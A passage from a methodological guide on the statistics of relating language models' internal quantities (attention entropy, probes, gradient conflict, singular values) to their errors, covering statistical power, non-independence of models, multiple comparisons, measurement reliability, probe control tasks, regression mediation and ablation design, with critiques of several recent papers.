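| 8 | 0.71 | −0.32 to 0.89 | 23% |
| 14 | 0.53 | −0.04 to 0.81 | 45% |
| 21 | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 | 64% |
| 29 | 0.37 | 0.16 to 0.73 | 80% |
| 63 | 0.25 | 0.29 to 0.67 | 99% |

Researchers usually aim for 80% power, so they need about 29 independent models to look for a true correlation of 0.5.

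Low power also inflates the correlations that reach significance. If the true correlation is 0.5 and many groups each test eight models, about a quarter of the groups will find a significant correlation. Those correlations will all be above 0.71 and will average around 0.80. If only these are published, readers will see a much stronger relationship than the real one. *Power failure* (Button, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2013) describes this effect, known as the winner's curse, in neuroscience.

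Even without selection, correlations in small samples change a lot as data are added. Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013), in *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, simulated studies that add one participant at a time and recorded when the correlation settled close to its true value. In typical cases this took about 250 participants. Comparisons of released models rarely include that many models, and comparisons that large contain many closely related ones.

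In a small sample, a few unusual models can also determine the result. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on questions about linguistics and literature. Parameter count correlated with the average score at 0.56, which was significant. But the three best performers were proprietary models whose sizes are not public, so the researchers had to assign sizes to them. Among the other 14 models, no correlation between size and answer quality was significant. That doesn't show that size is irrelevant, since a test on 14 models would miss a true correlation of 0.5 more than half the time.

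### Why models are not independent data points

The figures above assume that each model provides separate evidence, but models from the same family don't. Models from different families can be related too, because developers train some small models on a larger model's outputs (distillation), and different companies may train on the same web pages. Models can therefore fail alike for reasons unrelated to the internal quantity. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) cites earlier evidence that models from different leading labs choose the same wrong answers more often than their individual error patterns would predict.

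Counting several checkpoints of each model as separate points makes the problem worse. Suppose a researcher takes ten checkpoints from each of eight models, and that both the quantity and the error rate correlate at 0.9 between any two checkpoints of the same model. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ₁ × ρ₂)

where n is the number of points, m is the number per model, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the two within-model correlations. The 80 checkpoints are worth 80 / (1 + 9 × 0.81), or about 10 independent points. A researcher who treats them as 80 will call any correlation above 0.22 significant, when the threshold should be about 0.63.

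The same issue arises with languages. Measuring 21 models in nine languages gives 189 points, but they aren't independent, because they come from only 21 models and nine languages. Holmström and colleagues avoided pooling the points by computing a separate correlation for each model. These correlations aren't 21 independent tests either, because they all use the same nine languages. If all the models were trained on little text in one language, that language will affect all 21 correlations in the same way.

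The usual way to allow for dependence between data points from the same model is to resample whole models. In an ordinary bootstrap, the researcher draws data points at random with replacement, recomputes the correlation, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. To resample whole models, the researcher draws models instead of data points and includes all of a model's checkpoints or languages each time it is drawn.

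Tieman and Markou tested whether pairs of models that write differently share fewer wrong answers. They measured how differently two models write by how well their responses compress together. Their 38 models form 703 pairs, but each model appears in 37 of them, so one odd model can affect 37 points. They therefore resampled the models and rebuilt the pairs each time. After they controlled for capability and similarity of meaning, the correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, with an average of −0.22, but the interval from resampling models excluded zero on only four. The narrower interval they give for the average, −0.31 to −0.12, comes from the variation between benchmarks. All ten benchmarks use the same 38 models, so that interval doesn't show how the average would change with a different set of models.

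If families differ systematically, the researcher should draw whole families with replacement, which requires a reasonable number of them. Three families give only ten distinct combinations, some of which contain one family repeated three times. With so few families, it is more informative to leave out each one in turn and report every result, alongside the within-family permutation test described earlier.

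### The cost of searching

Researchers rarely start with a single internal quantity. They may compute attention entropy and effective rank at several layers, average each over different tokens, and report the combination that best tracks the errors. If 20 such combinations were independent and none was related to the errors, the probability of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With eight models, the largest of the 20 correlations would typically be about 0.74 in absolute value.

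The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of choices. With eight models and 20 choices, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.90. This is too strict when the choices overlap, as neighbouring layers usually do. A permutation test can account for the overlap if the researcher records the largest of the 20 correlations after each shuffle. These maxima show how strong the best result would be by chance. The test works only if it includes every choice the researcher tried.

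Searching for the strongest correlation also exaggerates its size. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) found that many brain-imaging researchers had selected small regions because their activity correlated with a behavioural measure, then reported the correlation within those regions. This selection favoured regions where chance errors had pushed the correlation up, so the reported figures were too high even where a real relationship existed. A researcher who picks the layer with the strongest correlation and reports that correlation in the same models makes the same mistake. Choosing the layer on one set of models and measuring the correlation on another avoids it.

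### Measurement reliability

Noisy measurements weaken a correlation. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variation between models that would reappear if the researcher measured them again. If the noise in the two measurements is independent, then on average

observed r ≈ true r × √(reliability of the quantity × reliability of the error rate)

For example, suppose several models have true error rates near 30%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each answers its own random set of 100 questions. Sampling error adds a variance of about 21 squared points to the true variance of 25, so the reliability is 25/46, or 0.54. Even with a perfectly measured internal quantity, a true correlation of 0.80 would appear as 0.59. With 1,000 questions per model, the reliability rises to 0.92 and the observed correlation to 0.77. Adding questions brings the observed correlation closer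 to the true one, but the confidence interval still depends on the number of models.

Psychologists have long corrected for this attenuation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root in the formula. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, show that this correction can fail badly when the reliabilities are uncertain. They compared two scores for how difficult an image is for a classifier to learn, computed from two training runs. Within each of the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, they correlated the scores over about 500 images. In 70 categories, the corrected correlation was above 1 in absolute value, which is impossible for a true correlation, and the largest was about 24,000. This happened because some estimated reliabilities were close to zero, which made the divisor close to zero too.

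Estimating the reliabilities from separate training runs doesn't fix this. Li and Ni prove that, under fairly general conditions, the correction still has an infinite mean squared error even when both estimated reliabilities are positive. They propose correcting only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper ends of their confidence intervals, which makes the correction smaller. In simulations with 50 data points and reliabilities of 0.2, this rule left the correlation uncorrected 87% of the time. With 500 points, it usually applied the correction and more than halved the squared error. With only eight models and noisy measurements, it is therefore better to report the uncorrected correlation.

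The correction also fails if the two measurements share noise. Li and Ni found that the errors in their two difficulty scores correlated at 0.28 when both scores came from the same training run. In a simulation, errors correlated at about that level raised the estimated correlation by 0.15. A researcher who computes attention entropy and the error rate from the same sampled answers runs a similar risk, since an unlucky batch of answers may affect both. Measuring them on separate batches removes the shared noise. When Li and Ni took their scores from different runs, over all 50,000 images, the correlation was 0.64 before correction and 0.88 after.

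### An audit of gradient conflict

*Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding—Generation Trade-Off?* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies many of these checks to one family of internal quantities. Some models learn both to interpret images and to generate them. During training, each task has a gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would increase that task's loss fastest. The gradients conflict if they point in opposing directions, which researchers measure with the cosine of the angle between them. Researchers have recently proposed several designs to reduce this conflict, assuming that the finished model will then do better at both tasks.

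To test the assumption, Jiang and colleagues trained 63 small transformers, each with 3.2 million parameters, on coloured 5 × 5 grids. The models had to draw a grid from a description and answer questions about it. The 63 runs covered seven ways of combining the gradients, three mixtures of the two tasks and three random seeds. The outcome measure was each model's average accuracy on the two tasks.

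Conflict early in training did not significantly predict the final score. The strongest correlation was −0.20, for the average size of the conflict across layers, with an interval from −0.46 to 0.08. (The abstract gives 0.145 as the strongest value, but that leaves out this measure.) Three other measures correlated with the score at the end of training: the cosine at −0.32, the share of layers in conflict at 0.34, and the share of the gradient that a conflict-removal method would delete at 0.37. A lower cosine means more conflict, so all three associate more conflict with better scores, the opposite of what the designs assume. Jiang and colleagues treat the three results as inconsistent because their signs differ, but the signs differ only because the cosine falls as conflict rises.

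Differences between the training methods may explain this. The MGDA method had the least conflict, with 21% of layers affected, but scored only 0.39 on understanding, while five of the other six methods scored 0.62 or more. Across the seven methods, the average share of layers in conflict and the average final score have a rank correlation of 0.68, but with so few methods it would need to be about 0.79 to be significant. The published intervals come from resampling individual runs, so they don't account for the small number of methods.

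The ratio of the two gradients' sizes correlated with the score at −0.65 across 252 checkpoints, but at only 0.02 among the 135 checkpoints from runs that had learned to draw. The ratio identified runs in which drawing failed altogether, but did not track the score among the rest. Other measures did track the score, which shows that the experiment could detect a relationship. The final training loss correlated with it at −0.93. Effective rank, a measure similar to RankMe, correlated with it at 0.70 across all checkpoints and at 0.47 in the runs that had learned to draw.

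Jiang and colleagues also intervened by removing, at every step, some or all of the part of the drawing gradient that lay along the question-answering gradient. They used four strengths of removal and three seeds. Removing all of it changed the score by −0.002, much less than the difference between seeds. This doesn't rule out a causal role, because the average conflict was only 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1 before any removal, so the experiment can't show what removing conflict would do in a model that has a lot of it. Across the five strengths, counting zero, the correlation between strength and score was −0.60, with a p-value of 0.29, so even a correlation this large over only five points is weak evidence of a relationship.

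A replication with 18 runs of a 6.7-million-parameter model gave similar results. No measure of conflict direction correlated with the score at more than 0.15 in absolute value, while the size ratio correlated at −0.42.

The audit's reliability and power figures need some adjustment. Jiang and colleagues tested the finished models on fresh questions and estimated a reliability of 0.982 for understanding and 1.000 for drawing. They took the square root of the product to get a ceiling of 0.991 on any correlation. But understanding and drawing are both parts of the score, and the formula should use the reliabilities of the two correlated variables, the conflict measure and the score. The conflict measures came from a batch of 64 examples and may be much noisier. If their reliability were 0.3, the ceiling would be about 0.55, and a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as 0.22.

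The paper states that 63 runs could detect a correlation of 0.362 with 80% power. That number is 2.80/√60, which is on Fisher's z scale and converts to a slightly smaller correlation of 0.35. The more serious error is in the figure for the 252 checkpoints, 0.178, which treats the four checkpoints from each run as independent. Jiang and colleagues set 0.3 as the smallest correlation that would count as strong. By the same approximation, a test on 63 independent runs would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about a third of the time. The audit is therefore good evidence against a strong relationship in these small models, and weaker evidence against a moderate one.

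### A correlation that changes sign

How a variable is computed can matter as much as the number of models. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) asked whether larger models make more severe errors. Language-model judges scored answers to 10,000 questions on a scale from 0 (correct) to 4 (a major fabrication). For each model, Wang then estimated a slope, borrowed from earthquake research, that describes how quickly errors become rarer as they become more severe. A low slope means severe errors make up a relatively large share of the model's errors.

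The slope is calculated only from errors above a cutoff, and the choice of cutoff changed the sign of the slope's correlation with log size among 14 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Wang's default method picks a separate cutoff for each model. With that method, the correlation was −0.56, so larger models seemed to have a greater share of severe errors. The correlation was +0.84 with the cutoff fixed at 1.5 for every model, and +0.79 with a rule that set it at 0.5 for every model.

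Wang interprets the two results to mean that larger models make fewer small slips and that a higher proportion of their remaining errors are fabrications. But the negative correlation may come largely from measuring small models above a higher cutoff. Five of the six models under 10 billion parameters had a published cutoff of 3.0, compared with one of the eight larger models. Raising the cutoff also tends to raise the slope for the same model. Llama-3.2-3B's slope, for instance, was 0.29 with a cutoff of 0.5 and 0.47 with a cutoff of 1.5. Computing every model's slope with the cutoff fixed at 2.5 or 3.0 would test this explanation directly.

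The statistical support is also weaker than it appears. Wang reports a p-value of 0.006 for the correlation of −0.56, but the correct value for 14 models is about 0.037, which the paper lists for an identical correlation elsewhere. The 95% interval runs from −0.84 to −0.04. Controlling for the overall error rate weakens the correlation to −0.20. The paper also reports that the correlation stays significant when any one model is left out, but all 14 of those correlations are stronger than −0.56. They seem to come from an earlier version with 4,000 questions, where the correlation across all the models was −0.69.

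Wang also required each model to have more errors above its cutoff, and the correlation went from −0.56 to −0.93 as the number of models fell from 14 to 6. Wang describes the relationship as strengthening, since the remaining models have the best-supported slopes. With six models, though, the interval runs from −0.99 to −0.47, which includes the original estimate. With human ratings, the correlation was −0.86 across 11 models, but each model had only about 35 rated answers, which Wang acknowledges is too few for precise slopes.

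## Correlations across inputs within one model

Studying one model on many inputs holds size, training data and architecture constant and provides a much larger sample. With 1,000 independent inputs, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.20 runs from 0.14 to 0.26.

The inputs still differ in difficulty, which is now the main confounder. A question about an obscure award may spread the model's attention thinly because no word in the prompt points clearly to an answer. The model may also get the question wrong because its training text rarely mentioned the award. Attention entropy and errors then rise together even if entropy has no effect on the answers. A larger sample estimates this correlation more precisely but does not remove the confounding.

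### Holding difficulty constant

One remedy is to use minimal pairs, prompts that differ in a single respect, like Vig and colleagues' sentences about the nurse and the man. A researcher might ask each question with and without an irrelevant sentence, then check whether the model starts to fail on the questions where adding the sentence raises the quantity most. Comparing each question with itself cancels out its baseline difficulty.

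However, the irrelevant sentence causes both changes, so an average rise in both the quantity and the errors doesn't show that one affects the other. Differences between pairs are also ambiguous, because the quantity and the errors may both be more sensitive to the edit when the model barely knows the answer. Few edits change only one thing, since an extra sentence, for example, also makes the prompt longer.

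Another option is to sample several answers to the same prompt. Language models usually pick each token at random according to predicted probabilities, so one prompt can produce both right and wrong answers. Comparing the internal quantity between the right and wrong answers then holds the whole input constant.

Comparing successful and failed runs of the same prompt can't test a quantity measured on the prompt, because every run has the same activations until the model samples its first token. After that, the quantity differs only because the sampled text differs, and the text also influences the final answer. An early wrong step could therefore raise the quantity and also cause the failure, even if the quantity itself has no effect on the answer. Prompts that the model always gets right or always gets wrong add nothing to the comparison.

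Researchers can also estimate a question's difficulty as the share of other models that miss it, and control for it as they would for size. This score doesn't reflect difficulty specific to the model under study, perhaps due to a gap in its training data. Like controlling for overall accuracy, controlling for this score can also remove a real effect if the quantity causes failures in the other models too.

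The score is also noisy. Suppose true difficulty correlates at 0.60 with both the quantity and the errors, and nothing else connects the quantity to the errors. The quantity and the errors then correlate at 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36. Controlling for true difficulty would reduce this correlation to zero, but controlling for a score with a reliability of 0.80 leaves a partial correlation of 0.10. With 1,000 inputs, any correlation above about 0.06 is statistically significant, so the researcher would wrongly conclude that the quantity predicts errors among equally difficult questions.

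### Training and scoring a probe

Instead of choosing a quantity such as entropy in advance, a researcher can train a probe to find one that predicts the failures:

1. Run the model on many inputs and record the activation vector **h** at one layer and token position.
2. Label each input 1 if the model failed on it and 0 if it succeeded.
3. On part of the data, fit a direction **w** and a constant k so that σ(**w**·**h** + k) is as close as possible to the labels. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.
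4. Score the probe on the remaining inputs.

The score may be accuracy or the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher value than a randomly chosen success. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Testing on separate inputs is essential because **h** often has thousands of entries, enough for a probe to fit a small training set perfectly even if the labels are random.

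A probe that predicts failures may only be detecting how difficult the input is, or some other input property that correlates with failure. A quantity chosen by hand can be confounded in the same way, but a probe is more prone to this because fitting uses anything in the activations that helps predict failure.

### Control tasks

Separate test inputs don't prevent memorisation if the same words appear in the training and test sets. A probe for parts of speech could learn that "walk" is usually a verb without using any information about its role in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, relabels the dataset with these tags, and trains the same kind of probe on them. Since the tags have nothing to do with grammar, the probe can do well only by memorising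 which word has which tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes of ELMo, an early language model, were not selective. For tagging parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy. Accuracy and selectivity also favored different layers of ELMo. Probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate, but probes on the second were much more selective.

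Low selectivity, meaning a small gap between a probe's accuracy on real tags and on random ones, is hard to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe that reached 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the study, although another test had ranked it the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that the probe alone is responsible for learning random tags. Random tags are easier to learn from a representation that clearly identifies each word, whatever else it encodes.

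*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects that the control task is unlike natural language. In that task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, so the best strategy is pure memorisation.

The same idea can control for confounders other than word identity, such as position in the reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on internal states from a model's written reasoning to predict whether patching with a state (copying it into another run) will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could predict success from position alone.

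One control in the paper therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position and trains a new probe on the shuffled labels. The original probes had a higher AUROC than this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Position alone can't explain that difference. To control for difficulty, a researcher could likewise shuffle the failure labels among questions of similar difficulty.

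### Information that the network doesn't use

Even a perfect, selective probe can find information that has no influence on the output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, prove this with a tiny network that adds three digits, i, j and k. It has three hidden neurons:

| Neuron | Value | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|
| First | i + j | 0 |
| Second | i + j + k | 1 |
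| Third | k | 0 |

A probe on the first neuron recovers i + j perfectly, and a probe on the third recovers k, but only the second neuron affects the output. The probe results therefore don't show that the network first adds i and j and then adds k. For the input (1, 2, 3), the neurons hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. Replacing the first neuron's value with 9, its value for the input (4, 5, 6), leaves the output at 6.

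If the digits are independent and equally likely, the first neuron also has a correlation of 0.82 with the output. A control task wouldn't expose the problem, because the neuron does encode the sum.

Geiger and colleagues found a similar gap in BERT, a language model that they trained to judge the logical relation between two sentences. They looked for the relation between the sentences' object phrases, an intermediate result that would help with the task. Probes detected it at nearly every location tested, and scoring the probes by selectivity gave much the same result. The researchers then replaced the representation at each location with one from another example, and found only a few locations where BERT's answer changed as it should if the relation had changed.

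Their control tasks also show how much selectivity depends on the number of distinct items. There were too many possible phrases for the control probes to memorise their random labels, so the probes scored near chance. Quantifiers and negation use only a handful of words, so the probes could easily memorise the labels, and selectivity was close to zero. Neither result depended on whether BERT used the information.

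### Mediation by regression

When researchers can vary the cause of the failures but only record the internal quantity, they often estimate mediation with a regression method that the psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny popularised in 1986. It uses two equations:

M = aX + error

Y = c′X + bM + error

X might be the presence of irrelevant text, M the entropy of attention and Y the model's errors. The coefficient a is the effect of X on M, and b is the change in Y associated with a one-unit rise in M when X is constant. Raising X by one unit therefore changes Y by ab through M (the indirect effect) and by c′ directly (the direct effect). In linear regressions on the same data, the indirect and direct effects add up to the total effect, c.

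The estimate of b is the weak point because it relies on variation in M that researchers did not create. It measures M's effect on Y only if no unmeasured common cause influences both. In 2010, Kosuke Imai and colleagues formalised this assumption as part of sequential ignorability, which has two conditions. X must be as good as random given the measured background variables, and M must be as good as random among inputs with the same X and the same background variables. Randomising X guarantees the first condition but not the second.

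A small example shows how badly the method can fail. Let X be random, let U be the unmeasured difficulty of the input, and let M = X + U and Y = U. The four equally common cases are:

| X | U | M | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

M has no effect on Y, since setting M to any value leaves Y equal to U. But the equation Y = M − X fits all four rows exactly, so the regression gives a = 1, b = 1 and c′ = −1. The indirect effect appears to be 1 and the direct effect −1.

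The estimate of b is wrong because, among inputs with the same X, M is higher only when the question is harder. The estimate of the direct effect is wrong because the regression compares inputs with the same M. In the two rows where M is 1, the input with X = 1 must be the easier one, so X seems to prevent errors. X has no effect on errors by either route, but a researcher would conclude that it causes them through M and prevents them by another route, like the contraceptive pill in Pearl's example.

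The bias is smaller if M also varies for reasons unrelated to difficulty. If that independent variation is as large as the variation in U, the apparent indirect effect falls to 0.5. Controlling for U itself would bring it to zero, but controlling for a difficulty score with a reliability of 0.80 would leave it at 0.17. Collecting more inputs doesn't remove the remaining bias, because the estimate converges to the wrong value.

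### Steering confidence and measuring abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, combined regression mediation with an intervention to study when models decline to answer factual questions with four options. In the prompt, they warned the models that some questions might have no correct option and offered a fifth choice, to abstain. Every question had a correct option, so all the abstentions were unnecessary.

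They first asked GPT-4o 1,000 questions without the fifth choice, which was to abstain. It got 63.7% right. They recorded its confidence on each question, which was the probability it gave its chosen option, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions. When they asked the same questions with the fifth choice, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. An increase of 0.1 in confidence was associated with a drop of about 12 percentage points in the probability of abstaining.

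To control for difficulty, they ran GPT-4o 20 more times on each question with the options in different orders, and used the share of correct answers as a measure of difficulty. Confidence predicted abstention far better than this measure did. With both in the regression, difficulty was only marginally significant (p = 0.053). Difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain the whole correlation. But the measure averages over many orders of the options, so it doesn't control for anything about a particular order that affects both confidence and abstention.

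Stated confidence from a separate run also predicted abstention in all four models tested: GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. Linear probes on Gemma's activations just before the answer explained 58% of the variance in probability-based confidence and 39% in stated confidence. Probes on activations at the end of the question, before the answer options, explained almost none of the variance in either kind of confidence.

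Kumaran and colleagues intervened on Gemma. They took 25 questions on which the best real option was far more probable than abstaining, and 25 on which the margin was small. They subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first to get a direction, then steered the model by adding or subtracting multiples of it during 500 other questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the abstention rate was 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, 28.2% without steering, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

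A separate experiment varied GPT-4o's instructions, which told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a given threshold. Raising the threshold increased abstention, and the confidence recorded at the start still predicted abstention. Changing the threshold doesn't test whether confidence mediates the effect of steering.

The fitted model is a parallel mediation model, which has two mediators side by side. The first, the confidence shift, is the change in the best real option's probability minus the change in the probability of abstaining. The second, the policy shift, is the change in how likely Gemma is to abstain at a given level of confidence. Effects are measured in log-odds of abstaining per unit of steering.

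| Route | Effect | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Through the confidence shift | −0.55 | 67.1% |
| Through the policy shift | −0.22 | 26.2% |
| Direct | −0.32 | 39% |
| Total | −0.82 | 100% |

The paper gives the first two shares, and dividing the direct effect by the total effect gives the third. The three shares sum to more than 130%. Kumaran and colleagues note that effects from a logistic regression needn't sum to the total effect, because adding a predictor can change the scale of the other coefficients. If we divide by the sum of the three routes' effects instead, the confidence shift accounts for about 50%.

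The analysis explicitly assumes that steering and abstention have no unmeasured common cause. This is reasonable because the experimenters set the steering strength, but it is harder to rule out an unmeasured common cause of the mediator and abstention. Measuring each question's changes from its own unsteered baseline removes stable differences between questions. Controlling for difficulty as well gave a mediated share of 71.0%. Neither step accounts for other internal changes that steering might produce, such as a general preference for the fifth option, which might affect both the probabilities and the choice.

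The larger problem is that the first mediator is almost the same as the outcome. Gemma always gave its most probable answer, so it abstained exactly when the fifth option had a higher probability than the best of the other four. The confidence shift is the change in the margin between those two probabilities. Any intervention that makes Gemma abstain less must therefore change this margin, whether it acts on confidence, caution or a habit of choosing option five. The mediated share estimated by the regression is below 100% partly because the regression doesn't include each question's starting margin.

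The second mediator also depends on the outcome, because the researchers estimated the policy shift from the observed abstentions. The steering result is strong evidence that the direction controls abstention, but the 67.1% figure adds little evidence that Gemma's confidence in its answer transmits the effect.

### Editing attention and declining to give percentages

Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (*Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, 2026) used a similar regression but didn't treat the result as causal. They edited the query and key matrices, the weights that an attention head uses to score how relevant each earlier token is to the current one. Any matrix can be written as a set of directions, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the matrix stretches inputs along it. In selected layers, they deleted the 1% of directions with the largest singular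 values. This removes only two directions in a typical head, but the top 1% accounts for 31–41% of the sum of squared singular values, depending on the model.

Deleting the top singular values lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average score on five reasoning benchmarks from 57.9 to 35.1. A matched control, which subtracted the same singular values along random directions, lowered it only to 54.8. Across all 20 combinations of four models and five benchmarks, the deletion lowered scores more than the average of five such controls, and the difference was significant in 18. When the top singular values were shrunk instead of deleted, scores fell further the more they were shrunk. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama lost 3.9 points when the values were shrunk to 75% of their original size, 11.0 at 50% and 19.2 at 25%.

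Shihab and colleagues proposed that the deletion makes attention less focused, so that the model retrieves the wrong information and assigns values to the wrong names. They tested this on 400 examples, each with and without the edit:

- The entropy of attention in the selected heads rose by 42%.
- Retrieval mass, the share of attention on relevant names and earlier results, fell by 18 percentage points.
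- Errors that assigned a value to the wrong name or step rose from 12% to 33% of answers. Two annotators labelled the errors without knowing which version of the model had made them, and a third settled disagreements.

They then regressed the outcome on the presence of the edit, and added entropy and retrieval mass one after the other. With both included, the coefficient on the edit (c′ in Baron and Kenny's terms) was 46% smaller than with neither (c). Many researchers would report that 46% of the effect was mediated.

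Shihab and colleagues call the figure descriptive and assign no causal percentage to either mediator, because they randomised neither and both could share unmeasured causes with the errors. For instance, the edit might corrupt the scores in a way that spreads attention and separately causes mistakes. They also measured retrieval on the model's own written reasoning, so an early mistake could change the text and therefore the later attention. The figure is consistent with their account, but also with these alternatives.

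A permutation control tests the first link in the account, the concentration of the singular values. The measure of concentration is the sum of their fourth powers divided by the square of the sum of their squares. Four equal values give 0.25, while values of 3, 1, 1 and 1 give 0.58. The formula does not depend on the directions, so the researchers could rearrange them without changing the concentration. This still damaged several of the model's abilities, so preserving concentration is not enough to preserve performance. The paper does not quantify the damage.

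It does give one for a related control, which deleted the top directions and put the same singular values back along random ones. Llama's average score fell by 7.0 points, compared with 3.1 for the matched control and 22.8 for deletion alone. Shihab and colleagues take the difference between 7.0 and 3.1 as evidence that the learned directions matter. But putting the singular values back along random directions still removes the learned ones, and it causes less than a third of the damage that deletion does. If losing the learned directions explained the whole effect, the two edits should do similar damage, so the singular values themselves may also contribute.

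## Designing an ablation test

A regression on recorded values can't rule out an unmeasured cause of both the quantity and the errors. In an ablation test, the researcher removes the quantity and measures what happens to the failures, in four steps:

1. Choose a target, such as a direction or a set of attention heads, on one set of inputs (the discovery data).
2. Overwrite the target's value while the model runs on a separate, held-out set.
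3. Compare the failure rates on the held-out set with and without the ablation.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on matched controls, and compare the target's effect with theirs.

The held-out set is necessary because chance partly determines which heads have the largest effects on the discovery data. The same problem arises when choosing a layer by searching for correlations.

### The predicted direction of the effect

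If a model fails because a harmful quantity is present, ablating that quantity should lower the failure rate. Ablation can't test whether a model fails because a useful quantity is too weak. That test requires restoring the quantity by setting it to a chosen value, which a later section covers, and the failure rate should then fall. Ablating a weak quantity removes what is left of it, so if failures rise, we learn only that the model depends on the quantity, as it did on the name-copying head.

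In *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found some attention heads that drive a failure and others that resist it. They tested five models that take images and text, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The failure was accepting a false premise, for example in a question about an object that isn't in the picture. On 256 examples, they replaced each head's value with the one it took when the question had no false premise. They classed a head as driving the failure if this made the false answer less likely, and as resisting it if this made the false answer more likely.

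They then set groups of heads to zero on 500 held-out examples. In all five models, removing driving heads lowered the failure rate, removing resisting heads raised it, and removing the same number of random heads changed it little. On questions about objects, removing driving heads lowered the rate from 28.8% to 22.5% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 69.0% to 42.9% in InternVL3-8B.

General damage can also lower this failure rate, because a model that answers incoherently will accept fewer false premises. Accuracy on ordinary questions helps to distinguish such damage from a specific effect on the failure. Jiang, Wu and colleagues report this accuracy for a milder intervention, which removes the driving heads only when a probe detects a conflict between text and image. Accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original in three models, but fell by 4.7 points in InternVL3 and 6.5 in LLaVA-7B. Those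 two models also had the largest drops in failures, so part of their improvement may be due to damage. Random heads from the same layers as the selected heads would also have been a stricter control, because the selected heads were mostly in the middle and later layers, while the random heads came from any layer.

The definition of failure matters too. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested three models with about a billion active parameters on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the next word should be "John". One of them, OLMoE, ranked the correct name first on 58.6% of prompts. Removing attention heads that attend to the previous token raised this by 26 points. But OLMoE already ranked the correct name above the other name on 99.6% of prompts, and its errors came almost entirely from ranking function words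 or punctuation above both names, so the ablation can't have worked by reducing confusion between the names.

### Removing a direction

A direction isn't a separate part of the network, so researchers remove it by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it. For an activation vector **h** and a direction **v** of length 1:

**h**′ = **h** − (**v**·**h**)**v**

The number **v**·**h** is the projection of **h** onto **v**. After the subtraction, the projection is zero and everything perpendicular to **v** stays the same. For example, if **v** = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and **h** = (2, 3, 6), then **v**·**h** = 3.6 and **h**′ = (−0.16, 0.12, 6). The formula works only if **v** has length 1, so the researcher first divides the direction by its length.

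In a transformer, a single subtraction may not be enough, because later layers can add to the residual stream along **v** again. If the claim is about the direction throughout the network, the researcher has to repeat the subtraction after each layer.

The subtraction can also change more than the projection, because most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each layer processes it. If **v** accounts for three quarters of the squared length of **h**, removing it halves the length, and the rescaling then doubles everything that remains. Removing a random direction is a poor control for removing a direction this large, because it usually changes the length very little.

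### Choosing a replacement value

The formula sets the projection to zero, which may be an unusual value. If the projection is normally between 8 and 12, it is less disruptive to replace it with its mean, m, by adding m**v** to **h**′. The same choice between zero and the mean arises when ablating a head or any other component.

| Ablation | Replacement | Question it answers | Distance from normal activations |
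|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | What happens if the component contributes nothing? | Often large |
| Mean | Average over a reference set | Does the model need what varies between these inputs? | Usually small, but the average may match no real input |
| Resample | Value from another input, chosen at random | What happens if the component carries information about the wrong input? | None for the value itself, but it may conflict with the rest of the run |
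| Optimal | The constant that gives the lowest loss | How well can the model do without the component's information about the input? | Not restricted |

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies across the reference set. If every prompt in the set contains irrelevant text, mean ablation preserves the component's average response to irrelevant text, and that response could be what causes the failures.

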